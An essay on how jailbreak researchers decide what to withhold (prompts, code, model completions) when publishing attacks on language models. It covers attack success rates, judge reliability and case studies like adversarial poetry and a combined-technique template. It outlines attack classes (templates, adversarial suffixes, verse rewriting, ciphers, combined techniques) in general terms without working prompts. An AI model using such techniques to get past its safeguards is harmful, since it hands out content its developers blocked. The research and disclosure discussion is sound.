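# Withholding attack code, adversarial prompts and harmful outputs in jailbreak research papers

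## What a jailbreak paper contains and what can be held back

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers then published papers that measure how often attacks work on different models and explain why. Companies need this information to repair their models, but people can also use it to get forbidden answers, so authors have to decide how much of an attack to publish. Some publish everything, while others leave out the prompts, the code or the model's answers, or share them only with readers who apply and pass a check (gated access).

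### Refusal training and filters

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, some of which deals with poisons, malware and fraud. Developers then train it further, typically by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. They may also train it on known attacks. This further training changes how the model responds but leaves in place much of what it learned earlier, which a jailbreak can then extract.

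In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave two explanations for why safety training fails. First, training gives a model several objectives, and a prompt can make following instructions conflict with refusing. Second, refusal training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model may understand a kind of request it was never trained to refuse.

Filters are separate programs placed around the model. An input filter checks the prompt, and an output filter checks the completion, the text that the model returns. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic built for its Claude models. These check each answer alongside the prompt as the model produces it, because an answer can look innocent until it is read with the question. In one version, a filter that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes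 roughly a tenth of it to a slower, more accurate one. Stricter filters raise more false alarms, each of which blocks a legitimate user. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues concede that no defence is perfectly robust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, suggests that developers may need to combine several protections so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm. Refusal training, filters and monitors make up a model's safeguards.

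Open-weight models are harder to protect because anyone can download their parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Whoever runs a copy can leave the filters off, and the developer cannot recall or patch copies that have already been downloaded.

### How an experiment runs

The researcher starts with a set of harmful requests that the jailbreak is meant to make a model fulfill. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100, in ten categories of misuse taken from OpenAI's usage policies. Wei and colleagues used 32 drawn from model developers' own safety tests, plus another 317 that they did not look at until they had collected their data.

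Then comes the attack. It may be a template, a reusable text into which any harmful request fits. It may be an adversarial suffix, a string added to the request, which researchers usually find by automated search. Or a second language model may rewrite the request until something gets through. Chao and colleagues state the task formally: find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

Here G is the harmful goal, LLM(P) is the target model's completion, and JUDGE is the person or program that decides whether the completion counts as a success. The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

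ASR = (harmful requests that got a completion judged harmful ÷ harmful requests tried) × 100%

A jailbreak that succeeds on 178 of 179 requests has an ASR of 178 ÷ 179, or 99.4%.

The success rate applies to a specific combination of attack, model, requests and judge. Chao and colleagues searched for suffixes on Vicuna, an open-weight model, and the suffixes they found had an 80% success rate there. The same suffixes had success rates of 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. An attack's success on a model other than the one it was developed on is called transfer.

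Judges vary just as much. The same team compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. A judge that searched for set phrases agreed with the humans 56% of the time, while the best judge, a large language model with a tailored prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. Definitions of success differ too. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer without scoring its accuracy, whereas Cunningham and colleagues required an answer to meet at least half as many points of a grading sheet as an unguarded model's answer did. Because such scores measure a response against a criterion and not its capacity to cause harm, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out, a paper can report a very high ASR for answers that would help nobody.

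Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, each of which works across many harmful requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher whose team tests safeguards with leading developers, compares one to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information. Sources set different thresholds for the term, and Cunningham and colleagues use it for a strategy that consistently succeeds on a majority of the target questions in one field, such as chemical weapons.

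### The layers of a paper

A jailbreak experiment produces the code, prompts, logs and completions that support its results. Authors can release or withhold each of these separately, along with parts of the written account. The table lists the items roughly in order of how much they help an attacker, from least to most.

| Layer | Use to a defender | Use to a fellow researcher | Use to an attacker |
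|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that an attack exists | A reason to look | A problem to work on, with nothing to check | Knowledge that a search can succeed |
| Aggregate results | The rough size of the weakness | A figure to compare, on trust | A hint of whether the effort will pay |
| Results naming the weakest models | News of whose product needs repair | A comparison of safeguards | A choice of target |
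| Idea of the method | A class of inputs to test | A hypothesis to test | A starting point for trial and error |
| Full description | Enough to rebuild the attack for testing | Replication, with work | The same, for anyone with time and skill |
| Code | A supply of fresh attacks for testing | Direct replication, also on new models | A supply of fresh attacks for use |
| Ready-made prompts | Exact cases to block or train on | A rerun of the same inputs | Something to paste in |
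| Completions | Evidence of how serious the leak is | A check on the judge | The harmful content itself |

It is debatable whether prompts or code are more dangerous to release. Using a prompt takes no skill, but the prompt can stop working. Chao and colleagues tested the most popular template from a jailbreak-sharing website and found that it had a 90% success rate on Vicuna and 0% on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template because it was so well known. Code can keep producing new prompts after a developer blocks the old ones, though running it takes some skill and often computing power. Prompts are probably the more dangerous release over a week, but code may be over a year.

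A paper's results can also be sensitive. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, removed the names of the AI systems from the safety grades it published for its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. This keeps attackers from using the grades to find the systems that are easiest to jailbreak, but it also keeps customers from using them to avoid those systems.

The harmful requests can also be sensitive. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, names the general kinds of framing that succeeded but withholds the exact wording. It also withholds the descriptions of two test objectives and offers summaries of them only to verified safety researchers. Many papers, though, take their requests from public collections, so withholding them would hide little.

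A paper can apply a different rule to each layer. *ASCII Attack* (2026), which tested eleven open-weight models, prints its aggregate results, offers its prompt templates on request and keeps the models' responses on university storage. *SoK* (2025), short for "systematization of knowledge", is a survey of attacks and defences that releases prompts, attack implementations and outputs. It argues that reproducible comparison and the testing of defences justify the release, but acknowledges that misuse remains possible. The examples in the paper paraphrase the harmful details, so they reveal less than the released data.

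Chao and colleagues made the fullest case for openness. They complained that many papers were impossible to reproduce because their authors withheld prompts or code. They gave three reasons for publishing their own collection: most attack code was already public, search engines could supply most of the information that the jailbreaks extracted, and developers could train models on the prompts to make them more resistant. The argument about search engines is weaker now than it was in 2024, because it assumes that a model mostly repeats what is on the web, and models are getting better at working out things that no web page spells out.

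How much withholding achieves depends on whether people can get the withheld material another way. Someone may find the same attack without the paper (rediscovery) or rebuild it from what the paper discloses (reconstruction). Gathering known attacks in one place can also add risk, even when every part is already public. *MechAudit-40* (2026), which runs 40 attack mechanisms in one framework, acknowledges that it concentrates techniques previously scattered across papers and code repositories. It keeps its raw harmful requests and outputs in a controlled store.

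A completion is the harmful text itself, so fixing the model does not undo its release. The other layers in the table help someone get such text out of a model, and a better safeguard can make them useless. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks and their code repositories, examined the public artifacts of Chao and colleagues and found 1,803 responses, of which 940 were marked as successful jailbreaks. They included phishing instructions and scripts for deceiving people, all in plain text and without a warning. It is less certain how much harm they could do, because the benchmark's default setting stopped each answer at 150 tokens, or about a hundred words, and its judge sometimes marked harmless answers as harmful. A hundred words can be enough for a usable phishing email but would give little help with a weapon.

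### Where the habit of withholding comes from

People in software security argued over the same question decades earlier. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed vulnerability reports to the affected companies since 1988, according to its *Why We Wrote This Guide*. Coordinated disclosure developed around this work. The finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after an agreed or stated delay, called the embargo.

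By 2000 exploit code was the most disputed part of disclosing software flaws. Lemos (2000) reported both sides in a ZDNet news article, *CERT to disclose software flaws*. Marcus Ranum, the founder of a network-security company, argued that publishing everything was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", people who run attack tools they could not have written. Elias Levy, whose firm's mailing list sometimes carried exploits, replied that code was often the best way to explain a problem, and that some vendors would not act without proof that an attack was possible.

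Many jailbreak papers still follow CERT/CC (2000) in publishing the flaw but withholding the exploit. CERT/CC would not distribute exploits because, in its experience, malicious users harm more people with them than the few who benefit. It would make a flaw public 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. It could shorten that period if attackers were already using the flaw, or lengthen it if the repair meant changing a technical standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets 45 days as the default. Ideally the vendor fixes the flaw before publication, and the deadline is there for vendors who would otherwise do nothing.

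Withholding also has roots in research ethics. *The Menlo Report* (2012), written by a group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted the principles that the Belmont Report had set out for medical and behavioural experiments in 1979 to computer research. Its four principles are respect for persons; beneficence, which means weighing probable harms against probable benefits; justice in how these fall on different people; and respect for law and public interest. It lists malicious actors among the parties a researcher must consider, since they read published results too. It also notes that the balance of benefit changes with time because attackers may exploit a newly published flaw faster than defenders can deal with it, which is the reasoning behind an embargo.

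But *The Menlo Report* also includes transparency in its fourth principle, and it calls for researchers to document their methods and data and make them available for legitimate research under suitable controls. Since the report can support both an author who withholds a prompt and a reviewer who demands to see it, gated access is the obvious compromise.

Four of six major security conferences now refer to it, directly or indirectly, in their submission rules, according to *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026). Happe and Cito audited 54 papers from a neighbouring field, which present AI agents that can hack computer systems. Of these, 21 released their code and another six printed offensive prompts without the full code. Only four stated that they withheld the material or restricted access to it for security reasons. The remaining 23 did not mention availability, so a reader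 cannot tell whether the omission reflects caution or neglect.

### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A jailbreak may work on many vendors' models, whereas a software flaw is usually in one company's product or in a component whose maker is known. CERT/CC faced an early form of this problem when it described machine-learning classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, as vulnerable to deliberately misleading inputs. It had no obvious party to notify, because the inventors of the method had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that used it. A jailbreak researcher can at least name the main vendors, though not all of them have a channel for such reports. Setting an embargo is harder, because one company may repair its model in a week while another never replies. Publication would then warn the public about the flaw but also help attackers exploit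 the unrepaired model.

There may also be no complete fix for a jailbreak. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of a program and test the result, but a jailbreak exploits learned behaviour, and a developer who retrains the model or adjusts a filter may block one wording and miss the next. Wei and colleagues argued that the weakness may be inherent in current safety training and that making models larger would not remove it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, are more hopeful. They write that companies can usually implement a fix once they hear of a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. The two positions are compatible if a fix means stopping a particular attack rather than making the model safe. For open-weight models, even that fix cannot reach the copies people have already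 downloaded, so an embargo has no natural end.

Finally, a jailbreak may take no skill to use, even if it was hard to find. Someone with a working template only has to type a question into it, whereas someone with exploit code for a software flaw generally still has to find a vulnerable machine and get the code to run there. When Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack one of their filter systems, participants found only one jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The person who found it reported that it took 100 hours. Publishing that prompt would have spared every reader that work, but it would not have supplied the materials or laboratory skill that some of the answers call for. The danger of a published prompt therefore depends partly on the subject, since a fraudulent email can be sent as written but a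 synthesis route has to be carried out by a chemist.

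## Redacting what the model said

The most direct proof that a jailbreak worked is the model's completion, but that is often the text an author least wants to print, so most authors show less than the full completion. Readers can then usually check that the model agreed to help, but they have to trust the author that the help was any good.

### Ways of showing less

The simplest method is to cut the model's reply off after its opening. *TERM* (2026), a paper about a defence against jailbreaks, prints one line of each reply and adds a sentence describing the model's behaviour. In one of its harmful examples, the stored text itself ends after the model accepts the role the jailbreak assigned and says it can help, so even the authors don't have the instructions it might have gone on to give.

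Other authors mask the details that would make a completion usable, such as quantities and names. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) promises to release its source code but withholds concrete harmful samples and the names of high-risk materials, a policy it calls "minimal necessary disclosure". Masking suits a recipe that fails without exact figures, but it does little to make a threatening letter or propaganda safe, because the harm lies in the whole text.

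Some papers print only scores. *JailBound* (2026) releases code and aggregate results but withholds its attack records, and *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) also reports its findings in aggregate. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) suggests publishing the aggregate record and using redaction or controlled access when someone needs individual completions to verify a result.

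An author can also demonstrate the attack on a milder request. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) chose the questions for their benchmark, StrongREJECT, so that researchers could publish the answers. A non-expert with a search engine could answer any of them fully in under an hour. But such a demonstration reveals less about requests the web can't answer.

### A redacted appendix and an expert's opinion

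In 2026 Barton-Cooper published test results for a universal jailbreak but withheld the template. The tests put 179 harmful requests to 23 models from seven companies. An appendix shows part of one successful completion from each of six fields: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber. Each entry gives the request, the model, the judge's score and the opening of the answer. It also includes the first few section headings, the number of remaining headings and the answer's length, which ranges from about 1,200 to 17,500 words. Barton-Cooper removed quantities, procedures and technical parameters where they amounted to usable instructions, and in one entry masked the names of two materials.

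This format proves more than a single opening line would, because a reader can see that the model kept going and arranged its answer as a procedure. It also lets a knowledgeable reader question the scoring. The biological entry has a perfect score, but its visible title describes laboratory work common in gene-therapy research, so the model may have answered a safer question than the one it received. The headings carry some risk, since a complete list of stages would outline the work.

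Length and a willing opening are weak evidence by themselves that a jailbreak worked. Barton-Cooper found about a dozen completions from one Gemini model that began like the successful ones and then turned into long strings of adverbs. The judge scored these zero, but someone who saw only the opening and the word count could not have told them from successes.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers using StrongREJECT's scoring rules, and Barton-Cooper counted only perfect scores as successes. A second automated check looked for "successes" that opened with a refusal and found about 1% of them doubtful. That check examined whether an answer refused, how long it was and whether it contained steps or code, but it could not establish whether the steps would work.

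Barton-Cooper asked a biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to read a subset of the biological completions from Gemini and Grok models. The biologist judged that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed, but that the models gave extensive, actionable detail on topics with a high potential for misuse. This is much better evidence than the scores because it comes from someone who can spot mistakes. But Barton-Cooper did not report how many completions the biologist read, how they were selected or how many had serious flaws. There is also no comparable review of the cyber completions, although the jailbreak succeeded more often there (47% of the time, against 37% in the other fields).

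### Empty jailbreaks

Souly and colleagues showed in 2024 that a shortened completion can be misleading. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed the beginning of an answer about explosives. Souly and colleagues generated the answer three more times and read each version in full. All three began much like the published one but then became too general to help anyone. These were new samples, so they do not prove that the original answer was equally unhelpful, but the published extract gave no evidence that it was more useful.

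The team suspected that many claimed successes were of this kind, and built StrongREJECT to measure how useful an answer was. It has 313 questions in six categories, and a language model scores each completion by this formula:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it did not. The judge gives the answer two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is, and each rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for being specific and 5 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.875. An answer that is not a refusal but is rated 1 on both scales scores 0, the same as a refusal.

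Souly and colleagues then paid five people to rate 1,361 completions from 17 jailbreaks and four models. On the same scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only searched for refusal phrases overrated the completions by an average of 0.48, while StrongREJECT's judge overrated them by 0.01. HarmBench, a rival judge released at about the same time, did equally well, so the problem was the earlier methods rather than automated judging itself.

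When the team ran 37 jailbreaks on the full set of questions, only six averaged more than 0.3 against GPT-4o. Many published attacks were much weaker than their success rates implied. But GPT-4o was still easy to jailbreak. An attacker who tried every method and kept the best answer to each question would have averaged 0.95.

Two further experiments suggested why so many answers were poor. One tested the jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model already retrained to stop refusing. The other tested them on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. Neither model needed a jailbreak to answer, so any decline in quality had to come from the jailbreak itself. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make the answers worse.

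### The jailbreak tax

It is hard to grade a weapon design without being an expert, and hard even for an expert to know whether the model could have produced a better one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse mathematics and biology, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were right. They also reworded school arithmetic so that it appeared to be about bombs or drugs, which made an ordinary Claude model refuse it. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost:

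tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

The second figure counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answers. One 70-billion-parameter model normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. A jailbreak in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt imposed a tax of up to 91%, which would leave the model solving roughly 8% of those it answered. Other attacks imposed almost no tax. The size of the tax had no clear relation to the success rate.

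Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached a different result with newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on the company's Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length.

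Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of attacks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hid the request in a cipher, and a weak model may fail because it cannot decode the question. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. The jailbreak they considered strongest got past Anthropic's filters on 92% to 100% of harmful test prompts and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%.

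The newer study is the better guide to current models, though it covers one company's products and uses exam questions as a stand-in for harmful work. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning, and the average loss was 40% in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task. A jailbreak may damage a model's ability to plan a project more than its ability to choose the right answer from a list. Even so, assuming that a jailbroken answer is probably useless was reasonable for many attacks in 2024 but is unsafe for a leading model in 2026. If a paper redacts the completion, readers can't tell whether the answer was useful.

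### Can a judge's error rate replace the text?

Authors who redact can reply that nobody needs to see the completions if an expert has read some of them and the judge's error rate is public. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) lends this some support. It compared six judges with human labels on two collections, of 400 and 330 completions. The best judge, JADES, agreed with the humans 92.3% and 95.2% of the time, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. StrongREJECT came second on both collections. However, the team behind JADES also built the first collection.

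A judge's error rate does not carry over easily from one paper to another, because its effect depends on how often the attack really works. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 5.8% of failures. If half of all completions are real successes, about 94% of the completions it passes are real successes. If only one in fifty is, the figure falls to about 24%.

The judge's accuracy can change as well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that, under the conditions of a real attack, they often do little better than chance. Attacks can produce text unlike anything the judge was tested on, and an attack that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to find one that the judge wrongly counts as a success. The test included only completions that another judge had already counted as successes, so the result probably overstates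 how badly judges perform on ordinary refusals, but it does apply to the completions that a paper reports as successes.

Sometimes readers can discover a judge's mistake only by reading the model's responses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that translated requests into less common languages had an ASR of 96.0% when the judge looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when another judge applied StrongREJECT's criteria. The authors read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Readers of a paper that printed only the 96.0% could not have known this.

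A weakness of StrongREJECT is that it can pass answers that are convincing but wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 completions in which models gave deliberately false answers instead of refusing. A judge using StrongREJECT's rules passed 95.5% of them. Nobody checked each answer for errors, so a few may have been right by accident, but that could hardly explain such a high rate. When the team put the steps of harmless how-to instructions in an impossible order, the same judge changed its verdict in only 1.5% of cases.

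Wu and colleagues built a judge that looks up each of an answer's steps on the web and checks their order, but it still passed 42.2% of the deliberately false answers. Among answers that four existing collections had labelled as successful jailbreaks, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the samples from three collections and none from the fourth. These rejections show that the judges disagree but don't prove which is wrong. They are directly relevant to Barton-Cooper's results, which rely on StrongREJECT's rules. Under those rules, a perfect score means that an answer was detailed and persuasive, and only the biologist's review assessed whether it was correct.

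The reply is stronger when researchers measure the judge's error on their own completions. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that make many attempts, labelled 500 completions by hand without printing them. It estimated that 14% of the jailbreaks reported by one judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those reported by a stricter judge. But the stricter judge caught only 30% of the harmful completions that at least one of the two had flagged, while the lenient one caught 85%. Readers can use these figures to correct the headline result for both false positives and missed jailbreaks without seeing any harmful text.

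An expert review could be just as informative if it reported the size of the sample, how the authors chose it and what share of the answers would have worked. Having a second expert review the same answers would show how much the verdict depends on one person's judgement. These details wouldn't help an attacker much, so a paper that withholds the completions can still report them.

### Material that researchers may not keep

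Redacting a paper does not protect its author where creating or possessing the original output is a crime. Many countries make it a crime to possess sexual images of children as well as to distribute them, and some extend the law to generated images or written text. A research purpose is often no defence. An author in one of these countries may therefore commit an offence by generating the material or keeping the original for approved readers, even if the published version is redacted.

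Researchers then have to design the experiment so that it never produces the material. One option is to leave the subject out. Souly and colleagues avoided questions that included details of child abuse, sexual abuse, animal abuse, torture or murder, partly so that other researchers would feel able to publish the answers. But such a benchmark doesn't measure how a model responds to some of the requests it most needs to refuse.

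Another option is to test only whether the model refuses. Wu and colleagues recommend this for child sexual abuse material, synthesis routes for chemical and biological weapons, and threats against identifiable people. Any answer other than a refusal counts as a failure of the safeguards, however inaccurate. A researcher could stop the model after its first few words, which would normally show whether it had refused. For weapons, this measure loses a great deal of information because it counts a wrong recipe the same as a working one. Much less is lost for sexual material about children, which can be harmful without being accurate.

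## Withholding prompts while describing the method

Redacting a harmful output helps little if the same paper prints a prompt that would reproduce it. Authors often withhold the prompt too and describe the attack in general terms. This assumes that the idea behind an attack is less dangerous than the prompt's exact wording, which is true of some attacks but hardly true of others. Four cases from 2023 to 2026 show the difference.

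### The strongest attacks in *Jailbroken*

In 2023 Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods, mainly on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They printed several simple ones, using a mild request for advice on cutting down a stop sign. They omitted the prompts for their strongest attacks, which combined simple techniques, and described "in conceptual terms" how they had built them. They wanted to make misuse harder while the companies dealt with the problem. They had given OpenAI and Anthropic their preliminary results before submitting the paper, and they coordinated with both before publishing. In their disclosure statement, they don't offer the omitted prompts to other researchers or set a date for releasing them, although the stated reason for withholding them is temporary.

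Combining attacks made them much more effective. On GPT-4, three attacks succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of 32 harmful requests when used separately, and on 56% when combined. The strongest combination succeeded on 94%. But the paper names the component attacks, so a reader lacks only the wording and the arrangement. Wei and colleagues also pointed out that simple attacks can be combined in a vast number of ways, so an attacker may not need the original combination.

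Withholding the prompts made more difference for Claude than for GPT-4. A template publicly available on a jailbreak-sharing site already succeeded on 75% of the requests to GPT-4, so attackers lost little by not having the withheld prompts. The four popular public templates that the team tried each succeeded on at most 9% of the requests to Claude, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, but the best withheld attack succeeded on 84%.

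### Adversarial poetry

In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues at Icaro Lab in Italy reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that models often answer harmful requests written as verse. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, eight about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and the rest about hacking, manipulation and AI systems escaping human control. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies. Three judge models voted on the answers, and people settled doubtful cases. The average success rate was 62%.

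The team then had a language model turn 1,200 requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse. The requests succeeded 8% of the time in prose and 43% of the time in verse. This test better isolates the effect of verse, because only the form of the requests changed. However, the judges' rules counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so some successes may be the empty jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues warned about.

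The paper withholds its 20 poems but prints the results for every model and a harmless poem about baking that has the same structure. Its third version, from January 2026, describes the conversion prompt without printing it in full. The description includes the two constraints on the rewriting, the model that did it, and the use of five of the handwritten poems as examples of style.

The team gave contradictory impressions of how dangerous the poems were. It told Wired that they were "too dangerous to share with the public", according to Engadget's *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails*. But Matteo Prandi, a co-author, told The Verge that the poems were something "that almost everybody can do", as Futurism's *Under Wraps* reported. Bisconti called the team bad poets, and the lab planned a public poetry challenge, according to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers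 Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025).

Publishing a jailbreak poem can be dangerous even if such poems are easy to write, because a finished one spares the reader any trial and error. But if almost anyone can write one, withholding 20 of them mostly stops people who won't make a small effort. The security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* that the paper included no examples of the poems, and a reader of his blog called the reasons given for this flimsy. The reasons are stronger for the poems about weapons. Each poem contains its harmful request, so anyone who pasted one into a vulnerable model could get an answer on that subject without knowing what to ask.

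The same lab later extended the idea from verse to short stories. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) also withheld the prompts in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*. They argued that a high-level description was enough for professionals and offered to consider requests for access case by case.

### Known techniques and silent vendors

Harry Owiredu-Ashley, the independent researcher who published *ADVERSA* in March 2026, withheld his prompts but did not warn the companies whose models he had jailbroken. He had used an attacker model to try to jailbreak three leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The attacker succeeded in four conversations, three times with its first message. He ran only one conversation for each pairing of model and objective, which is too few to show which model is safest.

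He withheld the prompts because he thought their exact wording could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. Researchers who want to replicate the work can ask him for the full artifacts. He did not notify any vendors because the successful framings were already well known and he had found no new technical flaw.

These two decisions fit together badly. If the exact wording would help an attacker even though the framing is well known, it would also help a company, which could test its model on those sentences and train against them. The fact that a technique is public is a good reason for describing it openly but a poor reason for not sending the prompts to the vendor. (Telling vendors would have cost the author some time, and with four successes he may have doubted that they would be interested.)

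The paper also weakens its redaction by listing its attacker model among the materials it releases. In early tests, GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so Owiredu-Ashley trained an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 10,724 examples to write them instead. Anyone with the hardware to run this model could generate new prompts of the kind he withheld, although it sometimes refused and, in long conversations, tended to drift from its objective into friendly conversation.

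It is also unclear whether the completions are public. The paper lists conversation logs among its released materials but describes the generated content as stored in secured research logs.

### A safety tool that became a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper created a jailbreak unintentionally while working on monitors that detect when an AI agent is secretly misbehaving. He was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in August 2025. He needed realistic examples to train the monitors, so he built a pipeline in which one model wrote transcripts of misbehaving agents and another judged how realistic they were, so that the transcripts could be improved over several rounds. He planned to publish the code.

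On 9 September he pasted the prompt for the first model into an ordinary chat window. With minor changes, the prompt became a template that accepted any harmful request. He needed two or three hours to make it work reliably on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models of the time without adjusting it for each one. He dropped the plan to publish the code.

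In his later tests, safeguards varied widely between models. The template succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a fully harmful answer to every request, while three newer Claude models never gave one. Letting a model reason before it answered often lowered the success rate, but not always. The rate for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 99% to 24%, while the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 92% to 99%.

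Barton-Cooper also tried a variant that made a model give harmful advice to a user who had asked for ordinary help. He tested it only informally, but the result means the template could endanger people who never wanted a forbidden answer.

He published the results and named four families of technique that the template used, with references to earlier papers on each. He redacted how the template applied and combined them. AI safety institutes and affected developers can apply for an unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use. He also sent the template to the developers he could reach.

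He said he published this much mainly because every technique was already in the literature, and because defenders and the public needed to know that combinations of old techniques still worked. He also pointed out that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, had recently published its own findings on combined attacks. Even so, he was unsure whether someone could rebuild the template from his description.

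His most unusual redaction was to label the template's six components only by number in an ablation study, an experiment that removes one component at a time to see how much each matters. Removing component 1 lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 49 points, to 47%, on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing component 6 made no noticeable difference.

These figures show a public reader that a defence against one component might stop the attack on one model and only weaken it on another. But only developers with the full version can tell which technique to defend against, because a public reader can't match the six numbered components to the four named families. Hiding the names seems sensible, since they would also show an attacker which parts of a similar prompt to keep and which to drop. The public also lost less than it might appear, because removing a component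 shortened the prompt, and Barton-Cooper acknowledged that he had not fully separated the effect of the missing component from that of the shorter prompt.

The case also shows that a paper unrelated to jailbreaks may contain a dangerous prompt. If Barton-Cooper had published his code as planned, it would have appeared as a tool for training monitors, and a reviewer might have had no reason to look for an attack in it. He advises researchers, before publishing a tool that deliberately makes models misbehave, to ask how many changes would turn it into a working jailbreak.

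### When the idea is enough

Withholding a prompt protects people only to the extent that attackers can't get similar results from the description. The poetry experiment gives a rough measure of this. The model rewrote each of the 1,200 requests once and never revised a failure, yet the success rate rose to 43%. The attack therefore didn't require skilled writing, but the model had five of the withheld poems to imitate, so someone who knew only the idea might do worse.

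The handwritten poems had their greatest advantage on models that resisted the automatic ones. On Anthropic's three models, the automatic poems succeeded 5% of the time and the handwritten ones averaged 30%. On DeepSeek's three models, the figures were 72% and 92%. The comparison is rough because the two sets contained different requests, but it agrees with the results of Wei and colleagues, whose withheld prompts added far more to what an attacker could already do against Claude than against GPT-4. Withholding the exact wording is worthwhile because it may decide whether an attack works on a well-defended model, though attackers can do most of the damage on a poorly defended model with the idea alone.

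A paper can't really report an idea as simple as using poetry and also hide it, because the title alone is enough to start a reader experimenting. News coverage then adds detail. The team described some of its stylistic devices to Wired, whose article the AI Incident Database has archived. Federico Pierucci, another author, said that a request could in principle be reworded in countless ways, according to DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025). By December 2025, a month after the original paper, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) had taken up the idea in Portuguese.

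For an attack like this, withholding the poems after publishing the finding makes little difference to someone willing to write new ones, so the important decision is when to publish. Delaying publication could give developers time to train their models on verse, although they would then have to worry about other styles.

Barton-Cooper's template is at the other extreme, because knowing the four families of technique still leaves an attacker with many possible combinations to try. His own quick success is a poor guide to how long that would take, since he started from a prompt he had already refined for another purpose. But an attacker could still find the combination, as someone else independently published a jailbreak that used similar techniques.

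### When an example gives away the pattern

Authors often explain an attack with an example in which they replace harmful text with something harmless. Whether this is safe depends on what they replace. If the attack is a template, replacing only the harmful request still reveals the jailbreak, because attackers supply their own requests.

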